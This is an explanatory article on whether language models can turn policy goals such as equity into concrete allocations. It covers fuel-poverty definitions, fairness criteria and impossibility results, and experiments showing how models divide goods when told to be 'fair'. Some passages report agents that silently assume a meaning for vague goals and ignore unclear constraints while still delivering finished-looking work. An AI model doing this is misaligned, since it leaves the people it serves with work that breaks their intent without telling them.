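# Can language models turn policy goals such as equity into concrete decisions, and does model size matter?

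## What does it mean for a language model to carry out a policy goal?

A policy goal is an aim stated in ordinary language, such as "reduce inequality in energy costs" or "serve the most vulnerable". It does not specify what anyone should do, so somebody has to turn it into eligibility rules, prices and payments. Civil servants and charity staff have long done this work, and language models now do some of it. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes language models as increasingly entrusted with decisions where how they reach a conclusion may matter as much as the conclusion.

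A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A user or another program supplies the starting text, called the prompt, which can contain a question, instructions, data or all three. How the model interprets a word like "affordable" therefore depends on the prompt and on what it learned in training.

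Parameters are the learned numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Jadhav and More (2026) compared six models in *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*. One has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and another has 27 billion, all of them active. The second model is therefore smaller by total parameters but larger by active parameters.

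A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls this working "reasoning tokens". These tokens count towards the token budget, the maximum length of text a model may generate for one answer. If the working fills the budget, the model gives no answer, and the surrounding system has to use a fallback, a decision its designers set in advance.

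### From goal to decision in four steps

Translation is the work of getting from a policy goal to a concrete decision. It has four steps:

1. Choose a meaning for the goal.
2. Choose a measure, so that one outcome can count as better than another.
3. Choose the decision that does best on the measure within the constraints, such as a budget.
4. Return the decision in a form that a person or a program can use.

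The goal "make heating affordable for poor households" leaves open which households to help. In England, for example, the government publishes two counts of households in difficulty. Under the official definition, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Fuel Poverty Statistics in England, 2026 (2025 data)* (2026), a household is fuel-poor if its home has an energy efficiency rating of band D or worse and its income after housing and energy costs would fall below the poverty line. By that definition, 2.36 million households (9.4%) were fuel-poor in 2025. The other count includes every household that would have to spend more than 10% of its income, after housing costs, on energy, which came to 7.63 million households (30.4%) in the same year.

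Neither definition is a mistake. In *Fragile progress on English fuel poverty as millions remain under pressure*, the End Fuel Poverty Coalition prefers the 10% rule because it is easier to understand and can be used across the nations of the UK. But the two definitions classify some households differently. For example, a very poor family in a well-insulated flat falls outside the official definition, however much of its income goes on heating. A model chooses the wrong meaning when it picks one that the person who stated the goal did not have in mind, for instance by adopting the official definition for a charity that cares about such families.

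Suppose the charity does mean that heating should take a small share of income. The obvious measure is energy burden, a household's energy cost divided by its income. But a family that saves money by sitting in the cold has a low bill, so its actual spending makes it look fine. DESNZ therefore uses what a household would need to spend to keep its home warm. Using actual bills can cause large errors, at least for summer cooling in Arizona. *Unveiling hidden energy poverty using the energy equity gap* (Cong, Nock and colleagues, 2022) studied 4,577 households there, of which 141 had an energy burden above 10%. The researchers then looked for households that waited for much hotter weather than their richer neighbours did before using air conditioning, and found 86 energy-poor and 214 energy-insecure households. Only three households appeared under both methods, so a measure can miss most of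 the people whom the chosen meaning covers.

With a measure fixed, choosing the decision can look like plain arithmetic, yet the arithmetic follows whatever the measure rewards. England's Warm Home Discount is a rebate on energy bills aimed at households on means-tested benefits. DESNZ estimates that in 2026 it will cut the official count of fuel-poor households by 574,000, or 21%. On the 10% rule the same rebate moves the total only from 7.0 million to 6.7 million, about 4%. Much of the difference comes from the way the official efficiency rating works: it treats a discount on the bill as an improvement in the home. A typical band D home gained 3.3 points from the rebate in 2025. That is enough to carry a home just short of band C over the line and out of fuel poverty, with the walls and the boiler as they were. (These are the figures of March 2026. According to the government's *Fuel poverty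 statistics* page, the department reissued the report in August to correct a calculation error on benefit receipt.)

This step fails when a constraint is left out. Energy suppliers recover the cost of the rebate through customers' bills, but DESNZ's comparison of households with and without the rebate leaves that charge unchanged. If a model used the comparison to reduce either count and its prompt included no budget, nothing in the task would keep it from recommending a rebate for everyone. Jadhav and More acknowledge a similar gap in their simulation, where the subsidy has no levy to fund it and no cap on its cost.

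Finally, the model has to give its decision in a format the payment system can process, such as a list of household numbers with an amount beside each. A model can do everything else well and still fail at this step if it replies with a paragraph of sensible advice or runs out of tokens before finishing the list.

Mistakes in early steps also carry through to later ones. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) had models extract facts from research articles and then compute exact statistics from them. Small extraction errors often made the final figure wrong. Although the subject matter is different, a subsidy computed from a slightly wrong list of poor households could be wrong for the same reason.

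### Three roles for the model

A model can take part in this work in three ways.

- It can decide individual cases. It reads one family's application for a heating grant and answers yes or no.
- It can set levers, meaning numbers that a policymaker can set, such as a tax rate, a price ceiling or a subsidy weight. In Jadhav and More's simulated energy market, a model sets price limits, a subsidy weight and a carbon allowance every six hours.
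- It can write the code or the objective that another program then applies. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, had Google's Gemini Pro write scoring formulas from goals in words, and a separate program used the formulas to allot health workers' calls to mothers in a simulation of an Indian maternal health programme.

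The model's role determines how much of the translation it does and how easily anyone can check that work. A model that decides cases may go through all four steps afresh for each applicant, so it may judge the first and the four-hundredth by different definitions of "poor". A model that sets levers usually has less to interpret. Jadhav and More had already chosen a measure of inequality in energy burden and gave the model its current value, which left the model to choose four numbers. A model that writes code defines a term once, in the code, where a person who can read code may find the definition.

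### What "reasoning capacity" runs together

Claims that a bigger model or a reasoning model "reasons better" about policy can refer to any of three abilities: interpreting the goal, which includes choosing what it means and how to measure it; calculating a good decision once the measure is fixed; and following the output format. A model can be good at one and bad at another. For example, it may correctly interpret "affordable" as taking account of cold homes but get the arithmetic wrong, or it may produce a correctly formatted table of subsidies for the wrong households.

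A single test score mixes them. Suppose a test awards a point only when all three go right. The expected score is then

score = p(interpretation) × p(calculation) × p(format),

where each p is the chance that the model succeeds at that part, given success at the parts before it. A model with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.405. A model with 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 scores 0.42 and ranks higher, although it is worse at both interpretation and calculation. (The numbers are invented; the effect is not.)

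A fallback muddies the result further, because an unusable answer then earns whatever the preset decision earns. If a model returns a usable answer in a share u of cases, its average score is roughly

u × (score of its own decisions) + (1 − u) × (score of the fallback).

In Jadhav and More's experiment, one reasoning model used up its token budget on its reasoning steps, leaving 18 of its 20 outputs unusable (u = 0.1). Its result therefore mostly reflects the fallback that replaced them.

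Format failures are especially likely to distort comparisons by model size. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) tested how models handle probabilities. The smaller models often didn't answer in the requested format, so the researchers used a second, capable model to judge whether the underlying answers were right. Without this step, the larger models would have scored better partly because they followed the format. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested models on long step-by-step tasks, reports format failures separately from execution errors. Smaller models again had more format failures, but the overall rate was low, around 0.1, and format was not the main source of error. The size of the problem therefore varies between tests, and measuring it requires counting format failures separately.

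A model can also give a wrong answer because it was not attempting the task. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) calls this the "instruction-following confound". The paper discusses base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may continue a text in some other direction, so a wrong answer from one is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Training a model to follow instructions reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

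### Why this is an alignment question

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. With policy goals, a model can fail at this without anything going visibly wrong. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and that a task can be ill-posed even when the assistant could carry out every reasonable reading of it. Getting better at carrying out those readings does not help the assistant identify which one the speaker meant.

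Some gaps in an instruction are easier to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents (models that work through a task in several steps, with tools) on instructions with parts missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, the rate of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance with the constraint fell by 73. The user receives finished work whether or not the agent followed the constraint. An official might easily leave out a constraint such as "Do not raise anyone else's bill" because it seems too obvious to write down.

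*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models correctly guess what a prompt leaves out. The researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as travel advice and product descriptions, and left some of them out of each prompt. The models of the time met 41.1% of the unstated requirements almost without fail. They did best on general formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and worst on requirements that apply only under certain conditions, at 22.9%. Policies contain many such conditional requirements, such as a rule for homes off the gas grid or one for families with a newborn. The guesses were also unstable. When a supplier updated its model, sharp drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A ministry that left "poor" undefined could therefore find that an update had changed how the model interpreted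 the word, even though the prompt was the same. Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because putting more requirements into one prompt could lower performance by 19%.

A model given a vague goal could ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, factual questions, many of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models often identified the ambiguous ones, in many cases 60 to 80% of the time, but they also flagged many clear questions. When simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Newer systems do not clearly do better. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as place, period or population from research questions and gave them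 to three agents that search the web and write long reports, one of them built on GPT-5.4. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. The reports answered the original question less well, but their citations supported their claims about as reliably as before, so a reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong.

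That leaves the person who stated the goal as the last check, and checking is harder than it sounds. Behari and colleagues tested the goal of favouring mothers who were "technically challenged". The people who set the goal meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. In the published example, Gemini Pro's first formula favoured women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. The system then simulated the results and revised the formula, a process that raised scores on many other goals. Here the revised formula, which combined use of a husband's phone with enrolment through particular organisations, was also wrong because the simulation contained no information about what the phrase meant.

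Translating the formal version of a policy goal back into plain language helps people understand it, though not completely. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) describes a system that converts fairness requirements from plain language into exact settings and back. Participants matched settings to their plain-language explanations correctly 88 to 93% of the time. Their most common errors were confusing "strict" with "moderate" thresholds and mixing up closely related fairness criteria, which are the exact conditions an allocation can be tested against.

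## What can "equity" mean, and how does the meaning change the decision?

Suppose a town council has €60 a month to spend and a policy to "make energy costs more equitable". Three households have monthly incomes of €500, €1,000 and €3,000 and energy bills of €100, €120 and €150, so their energy burdens are 20%, 12% and 5%. The council could spend the money in at least three ways that fit the policy.

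- The council can treat everyone alike and pay each household €20. The bills fall to €80, €100 and €130, and the burdens to 80/500 = 16%, 100/1,000 = 10% and 130/3,000 = 4.3%.
- It can lower the average burden as far as possible. A euro takes 0.2 percentage points off the first household's burden (1/500), 0.1 off the second's and 0.03 off the third's. Every euro does most for the first household, which therefore gets all €60. Its burden falls to 40/500 = 8%.
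- It can lower the highest burden as far as possible. The first household then gets money until its burden is level with the second's, and after that the two share what remains so that they stay level. If the first gets x, their burdens match when (100 − x)/500 = (120 − (60 − x))/1,000, so x = €46.67. The second gets €13.33, and both end at 10.7%.

| Decision | Payments (€) | Burdens (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) | Gini |
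|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 12 / 5 | 12.3 | 20 | 0.27 |
| Equal shares | 20 / 20 / 20 | 16 / 10 / 4.3 | 10.1 | 16 | 0.26 |
| Lowest average burden | 60 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 12 / 5 | 8.3 | 12 | 0.19 |
| Lowest highest burden | 46.67 / 13.33 / 0 | 10.7 / 10.7 / 5 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 0.14 |

The last column is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that the Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912. It runs from 0, when all values are equal, to near 1, when one party has everything. For n values with mean m,

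G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × m).

Before any payment, the gaps between the three burdens are 8, 15 and 7 points. Each gap counts twice, so the sum is 60, and 60/(2 × 9 × 12.33) = 0.27.

One sentence of policy thus supports three decisions, and the second household gets €20, nothing or €13.33 depending on the reading.

Adopting the Gini coefficient as the goal would make the last split the best choice, but this measure is also flawed because it reflects only relative gaps. The council could pay nobody and raise the richest household's bill from €150 to €360. The burdens would then be 20%, 12% and 12%, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.12, lower than under any of the three decisions, even though no household would be better off.

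### Need, total welfare and the worst-off

Economists and philosophers have more general versions of these readings. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, define "equality" as equal shares: rᵢ = rⱼ for every pair of people, where rᵢ is what person i receives. They define "equity" as allocation by need, an idea that Karl Marx popularised in 1875. Every person must receive at least what they need:

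rᵢ ≥ qᵢ for every i, where qᵢ is the need of person i.

A strict version requires rᵢ = qᵢ, so that nobody gets more than they need either.

The definition is exact, but someone still has to set q. If the council decides that a household needs enough to bring its burden down to 10%, the first household needs €50 and the second €20. The fund has only €60, so no split satisfies the criterion. If the line is 12%, the first household needs €40 and the others need nothing, and the basic version allows the remaining €20, a third of the fund, to go to anyone.

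Three other criteria start from a number uᵢ for each person's welfare:

- Total welfare: choose the decision with the largest sum u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. This is the utilitarian criterion of Jeremy Bentham and, in the twentieth century, John Harsanyi.
- Welfare of the worst-off: choose the decision with the largest minimum, min(u₁, …, uₙ). It takes its name from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposed a principle of this kind for the basic institutions of a society. Economists now apply it to much smaller questions.
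- Nash welfare: choose the decision with the largest product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. John Nash used such a product in 1950 to model bargaining. Doubling one person's welfare counts the same whoever that person is, and leaving anyone at zero makes the whole product zero.

The worst-off criterion can leave ties, since two decisions may treat the worst-off person equally well. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) uses a refinement called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person under each decision, then the third, and so on.

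If a lower burden counts as higher welfare, lowering the average burden is the utilitarian criterion and lowering the highest burden is the Rawlsian one. But the decision depends as much on the measure of welfare as on the criterion. Suppose welfare is instead the money a household has left after its energy bill, which is €400, €880 and €2,850 for the three households. The Rawlsian criterion then gives the first household all €60 instead of €46.67, because it would still be the worst-off with the whole fund (€460). Nash welfare also gives it everything on this measure. If welfare is the payment itself, Nash welfare leads to equal shares, because 20 × 20 × 20 is the largest product of three numbers that add up to 60. Nash welfare can thus support either the most targeted of the three decisions or the least targeted one.

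In the household example, total welfare and the worst-off criterion both favour poorer households, because a euro reduces the burden more when income is small. The two criteria can also conflict. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, consider one ventilator that would multiply either of two patients' chances of survival by the same factor. If those chances are 20% and 60% and the factor is 1.5, the ventilator adds 10 percentage points for the weaker patient and 30 for the stronger. Maximising total welfare then means giving it to the stronger patient, while the worst-off criterion favours the weaker one, whose chance would otherwise stay at 20%.

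### Envy and fair shares

Other criteria come from fair division, the study of how to split things among people who value them differently. The notation vᵢ(Aⱼ) means the value that person i places on what person j receives.

- Envy-freeness: nobody prefers another person's share to their own, so vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for all i and j. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, trace it to George Gamow and Marvin Stern (1958) and Duncan Foley (1967).
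- Proportionality: each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total as they value it, so vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(everything)/n. Cookson and colleagues credit Hugo Steinhaus (1948).
- Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1): whenever i envies j, removing some single item from j's share would end the envy. In symbols, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) for some item g in Aⱼ. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, credit Richard Lipton and others (2004) and Eric Budish (2011).

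Envy-freeness requires the council to divide the €60 equally, since everyone prefers more cash to less. Proportionality also requires equal shares, because it entitles each household to €20. Both targeted decisions fail these criteria, neither of which takes income into account. The criteria suit people with equal claims, such as heirs to an estate, better than people with unequal needs. Han and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own set of criteria, which leaves out need and merit.

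When goods can't be divided, an envy-free allocation may not exist, even among people with equal claims. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) gives a short counterexample. If there are more people than goods and everyone values every good, someone gets nothing. That person envies whoever got something and has less than a proportional share. With one heat pump and three cold households, for example, no allocation is envy-free or proportional. Giving the heat pump to any of the three satisfies envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), because removing it would end the envy, so EF1 doesn't help decide which household should get it.

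EF1 constrains decisions more when there are many items, and it can then conflict with maximising total welfare. Suppose two families share ten identical food parcels, and one values each parcel at 10 while the other values each at 9. Total welfare is highest when the first family gets all ten, but this violates EF1 because the second family would still envy the first if one parcel were removed. A decision that maximises Nash welfare gives each family five parcels, which satisfies EF1.

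Celine and colleagues prove that only rules equivalent to maximising Nash welfare always satisfy EF1. This result covers rules that maximise a continuous function of people's welfare, where the function strictly increases as anyone becomes better off. It also assumes that everyone can be given something of value at the same time, and that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Under the same conditions, the result holds for the weaker requirement that envy always stay within k goods, for any fixed number k. A council that wants both total welfare and limited envy therefore has to decide which to prioritise when they conflict.

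### Comparing groups

A council may also worry about whether it treats whole groups, such as rural households, fairly. Suppose it gives out heating grants. Let D = 1 mean that a household gets a grant and Y = 1 mean that it needs one.

Statistical parity requires the same share of each group to get a grant:

P(D = 1 | rural) = P(D = 1 | urban).

Equal opportunity requires the same share of each group's needy households to get one:

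P(D = 1 | Y = 1, rural) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, urban).

Statistical parity goes by many names, and no one person invented it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity to machine learning. Nancy Cole had published an equivalent criterion for educational tests in 1973, according to the history *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018).

Suppose 40 of 100 rural households need a grant, and 20 of 100 urban households do. A perfect system gives 40 rural grants and 20 urban ones. This satisfies equal opportunity, since every needy household in both groups gets a grant, but it violates statistical parity, since 40% of rural households get one and only 20% of urban households do. Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity because it can forbid a decision that is right in every case. It can also permit bad decisions, such as giving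 30 grants to needy rural households and 30 to urban households drawn at random. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives several similar examples, where the group totals match but the treatment of individuals is blatantly unfair.

Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that statistical parity suits hiring and admissions, where an institution may want equal proportions across groups or the law may require them. Statistical parity also doesn't require a record of who was truly in need, and councils often lack one.

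The council could meet both criteria if it could afford 40 grants in each group. This would reach every needy household, but 20 of the grants would go to urban households that do not need them.

### The impossibility results

A third demand removes even that way out. Predictive parity requires a grant to be equally well targeted in both groups: the share of recipients who really need the money must be the same. Write p for the share of a group that is in need, t for the share of its needy households that get a grant, and c for the share of its recipients who are in need. In a group of N households, p × t × N needy households get grants, and they make up a share c of all recipients. So

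share of the group that gets a grant = p × t / c.

If t and c are above zero and the same in both groups, the groups can have the same share of people with a grant only if p is also the same. So when need differs between the groups, equal opportunity, predictive parity and statistical parity cannot all hold.

Dropping statistical parity does not end the difficulty, because people who are not in need can also compare their treatment. Chouldechova relates p, t and c to the false positive rate, which for the council is the share of households not in need that get a grant anyway:

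false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × t.

The formula follows from the same count. For every needy recipient there are (1 − c)/c recipients who are not in need, and the group has (1 − p) × N households not in need. Suppose that in both groups the council reaches 75% of needy households and 75% of recipients are in need. In the rural group, 30 grants go to needy households and 10 to others, a false positive rate of 10/60, or 16.7%. In the urban group, 15 go to needy households and 5 to others, a rate of 5/80, or 6.3%. Better design cannot equalise the two rates while t and c are the same in both groups, unless every grant goes to a household in need (c = 1).

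Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. When the rates differ like this, an imperfect tool whose high-risk ratings are equally accurate for both groups must have unequal error rates.

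Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions:

1. Within each group, a score means what it says: of the people who get a score of 0.3, 30% have the property in question.
2. People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
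3. People who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the property is equally common in both groups. If the conditions hold approximately, one of those two exceptions must also hold approximately. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including human judgment, so a larger or more careful model cannot avoid this conflict unless the data allow near-perfect prediction.

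Researchers disagree about how much the results matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several positions. Brian Hedden argues that only the first of the three conditions is necessary for fairness. If so, the theorem shows no conflict within fairness, because fairness does not require the other two. Lily Hu replies that unless a score is perfectly accurate, it will not mean the same thing for every group a person belongs to, even if it does for one pair of groups. Ben Green and Hu object to treating any conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible, which they call "mistaking the map for the territory".

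Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the problem comes from judging decisions in isolation. The council can act on this objection. Rural households may need more grants because their homes leak heat, and insulating those homes would bring the two rates of need closer together. The formulas would still hold, but the council would have to give up less. Insulation takes years, though, and the council still has to decide about this winter's grants.

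### Who should choose the meaning?

One view is that elected legislators should decide what "equity" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* uses value added tax as an example. The UK Parliament has set the rate at 20%. It could instead let tax collectors charge more or less, but that would give them Parliament's taxing power, and taxpayers could no longer know what they owed. A subsidy formula also determines who pays and who receives, so on this view, a legislature that writes "equitable" and leaves the rest to a ministry or its software has not done its job.

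*Accountable Algorithms*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, discusses tools for proving that a program follows a policy. Such tools generally need a precise definition of fairness to enforce, and the article leaves policymakers to decide which definition fits their goals.

The opposing view is that legislators often choose vague words on purpose. Traffic law sets exact speed limits, but it also forbids careless driving, because drivers can be dangerous in too many ways for one measurable rule to cover. Under a standard such as "reasonable care", the people applying the law decide what care requires in each case. The reason for vagueness can also be political. Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms* explains that laws are often ambiguous because agreeing on an exact meaning would have been infeasible. If the town councillors had been required to choose between the average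 burden and the highest burden, they might have passed nothing.

In medicine, applying one meaning of equity in all circumstances would do harm. Echenique and colleagues describe how hospitals commonly put the sickest patients first in normal times but switch to saving the most lives in an emergency. New York State's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in an influenza pandemic made that switch explicit. In education, by contrast, governments have responded to crises by moving money towards vulnerable students.

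A rule for when to switch between criteria can contradict itself. In the example of the two patients, suppose a hospital maximises total welfare in a crisis, when overall welfare is below 40%, and helps the worst-off when it is higher. If the hospital assumes a crisis, it treats the stronger patient, and average survival is 55%, which is too high to count as a crisis. If it assumes normal times, it treats the weaker patient, and welfare is now measured by the worst-off patient's chance of survival, which is 30% and so counts as a crisis. Echenique and colleagues avoid this contradiction by requiring the welfare level that selects the criterion to match the level that the criterion produces.

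American courts have had to decide how vague a legislature's instructions may be. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to support services at "affordable" rates and to collect "sufficient" contributions to fund them. Opponents argued that the contributions were taxes and that setting them was a "quintessentially legislative power" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*). The FCC pointed to the statute's six principles and its rules on who pays and what the money is for. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by six votes to three. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025), the majority held that Congress had given enough guidance, and read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum for the contributions.

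The ruling lets a legislature leave the amounts to an agency that must follow the statute's principles and can be taken to court. The case for vagueness also relies on someone who knows the circumstances and can defend a choice, so it does not automatically apply to a language model. A payment system cannot stay vague, because it has to send each household a particular sum. The council can keep its broad sentence and ask an official to record, before the first payment, that "equitable" this winter means making the highest burden as low as possible. *Accountable Algorithms* leaves room for this, since it rejects relying entirely on criteria fixed in advance and argues that people should be able to review fairness afterwards. If nobody chooses a meaning, the model will, and Cookson and colleagues found that models told only to be "fair" tended to favour total welfare over freedom from envy.

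## What do models do when told to be fair, and does an exact definition help?

Cookson and colleagues found that models told to be "fair" favoured total welfare. In their experiment, three models divided goods among people who valued them differently. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 and now several generations old. Each prompt listed what every good was worth to every person and asked for a fair allocation, without defining "fair". The models had to list who got what without writing out any reasoning.

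The researchers generated most of the problems at random. The standard problem had five people and fifteen goods. A program drew a "market value" for each good, so that some goods were desirable to nearly everyone. It then gave each person a number of points, between 30 and 70 per good in the standard setting, and distributed them over the goods roughly in line with the market values. One person could therefore value the whole collection more than twice as highly as another. The larger this difference, the more total welfare conflicts with freedom from envy. The researchers also varied the number of people, the number of goods and the spread of points, with 200 problems at each setting.

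Each allocation received two main scores. The welfare score is its total welfare as a share of the largest total possible. The envy score measures how close it comes to envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). For each pair of people, the value one person places on their own share is divided by the value they place on the other's share with one good removed. The envy score is the lowest of these ratios, capped at 100%.

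Suppose two people divide six identical heaters, each worth 60 points to the first person and 40 to the second. Giving all six to the first person yields the highest total welfare, 360 points. If the first person gets five and the second gets one, the total is 340 points, or 94% of the maximum. The envy score leaves out one of the first person's five heaters and compares the two shares by their worth to the second person. That person's own heater is worth 40 points and the other four are worth 160, so the score is 40/160 = 25%. With three heaters each, total welfare falls to 83% of the maximum and the envy score rises to 100%.

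The models' average scores resemble the split of five and one:

| | Total welfare (%) | EF1 (%) | Full envy-freeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 35 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94 | 17 | 8 |
| Nash welfare algorithm | 86 | 100 | 67 |

The last row is an ordinary program that finds the allocation with the largest Nash welfare. (The figures are average scores, so 35% does not mean that 35% of GPT-4o's allocations satisfied EF1.)

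When the researchers widened the gap between people's point totals, the algorithm gave up total welfare to keep its envy score at 100%, while the models gave up some of their envy score to preserve total welfare. The models behaved much the same whether the story involved siblings dividing heirlooms or company teams dividing machines. But when there were exactly as many goods as people, they tended to give everyone one item, even if that reduced total welfare somewhat.

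The researchers also tested the models on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that divides goods among its users, and the models caused less envy there. Everyone on Spliddit spreads the same 1,000 points over the goods, so nobody gains from having larger numbers. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the models also caused less envy than on random problems with equal totals. The researchers chose their random method partly because it sharpens the conflict between reducing envy and raising total welfare, so the table probably overstates how much envy these models would cause in an ordinary inheritance.

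The scores may reflect a preference for total welfare or just a shortcut. Giving each good in turn to whoever values it most maximises total welfare and takes no planning, whereas EF1 requires comparing whole bundles. Some evidence suggests the models took the shortcut. Claude and Gemini achieved higher total welfare when the prompt listed the values good by good, which makes it easy to see who values each good most. The ban on written reasoning may also have contributed, since *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that forcing models to answer briefly made their allocations more utilitarian.

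### Leaving out the word "fair"

Cookson and colleagues then tried two wordings that stated the goal exactly. One asked for an EF1 allocation, described EF1 as a fairness criterion and defined it mathematically. The other stated the same condition as a puzzle about numbers, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. A puzzle of this kind might give the model a table and ask it to assign each column to a row. For any two rows, the first row's entries in its own columns must add up to at least as much as its entries in the other row's columns, after leaving out one of the other row's columns.

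With the first wording, all three models produced less envy than when told only to be "fair". Their envy scores still fell as the gap between people's point totals grew, which suggests that total welfare still influenced the result. With the puzzle, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed level as the gap grew, but Claude's still fell.

The researchers argue that words like "fairness" lead a model to mix its own notions of what is fair with the stated criterion. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini fit this explanation. Inability can't fully account for their earlier scores, because both did better on the same mathematical task once the setting was removed. But the puzzle removed both the word "fair" and the people and goods, so the experiment doesn't show which of these had lowered the scores. The explanation also doesn't account for Claude, which still favoured total welfare when fairness wasn't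 mentioned. When there were more people to satisfy, the models did worse by a similar amount under every wording, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of the calculation.

How much a definition helps also depends on the problems. In an earlier version of the work, *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah drew every value independently, which makes the conflict between envy and total welfare milder. On these problems, asking explicitly for EF1 improved the envy score only for GPT-4o, and asking for the largest Nash welfare or total welfare also changed little.

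### People choose equal outcomes more often

People who ask for fairness may not mean EF1 or total welfare. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared models with people on ten small problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe. The models were again GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus Llama 3 70B, also from 2024. Each model answered every problem 100 times and could explain its reasoning before choosing an allocation.

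One problem has three people, three goods and five units of money. The first person values the goods at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If the first person gets the first good, the second person the second and the third person the third, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, for a total of 135 out of a possible 140. This solution made up 55.1% of the human answers. GPT-4o proposed it 8 times in 100, Gemini twice, and Claude and Llama never.

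The same difference appears across the ten problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each criterion, where "equal outcomes" means the smallest possible gap between the best-off and the worst-off person:

| | Equal outcomes | Envy-freeness | Best for the worst-off | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
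| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

These rates partly reflect how many solutions each criterion allows. One problem has 28 envy-free allocations and only one with equal outcomes, so a model could produce an envy-free allocation without aiming for one. The models' explanations describe giving out goods one at a time to people who value them highly, which sometimes avoids envy but rarely produces equal outcomes.

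The human answers aren't obviously the right standard either. In almost every one of these problems, some allocation would make at least one person better off than equal outcomes would, and nobody worse off. Someone who values that gain more than equality could prefer the models' answers.

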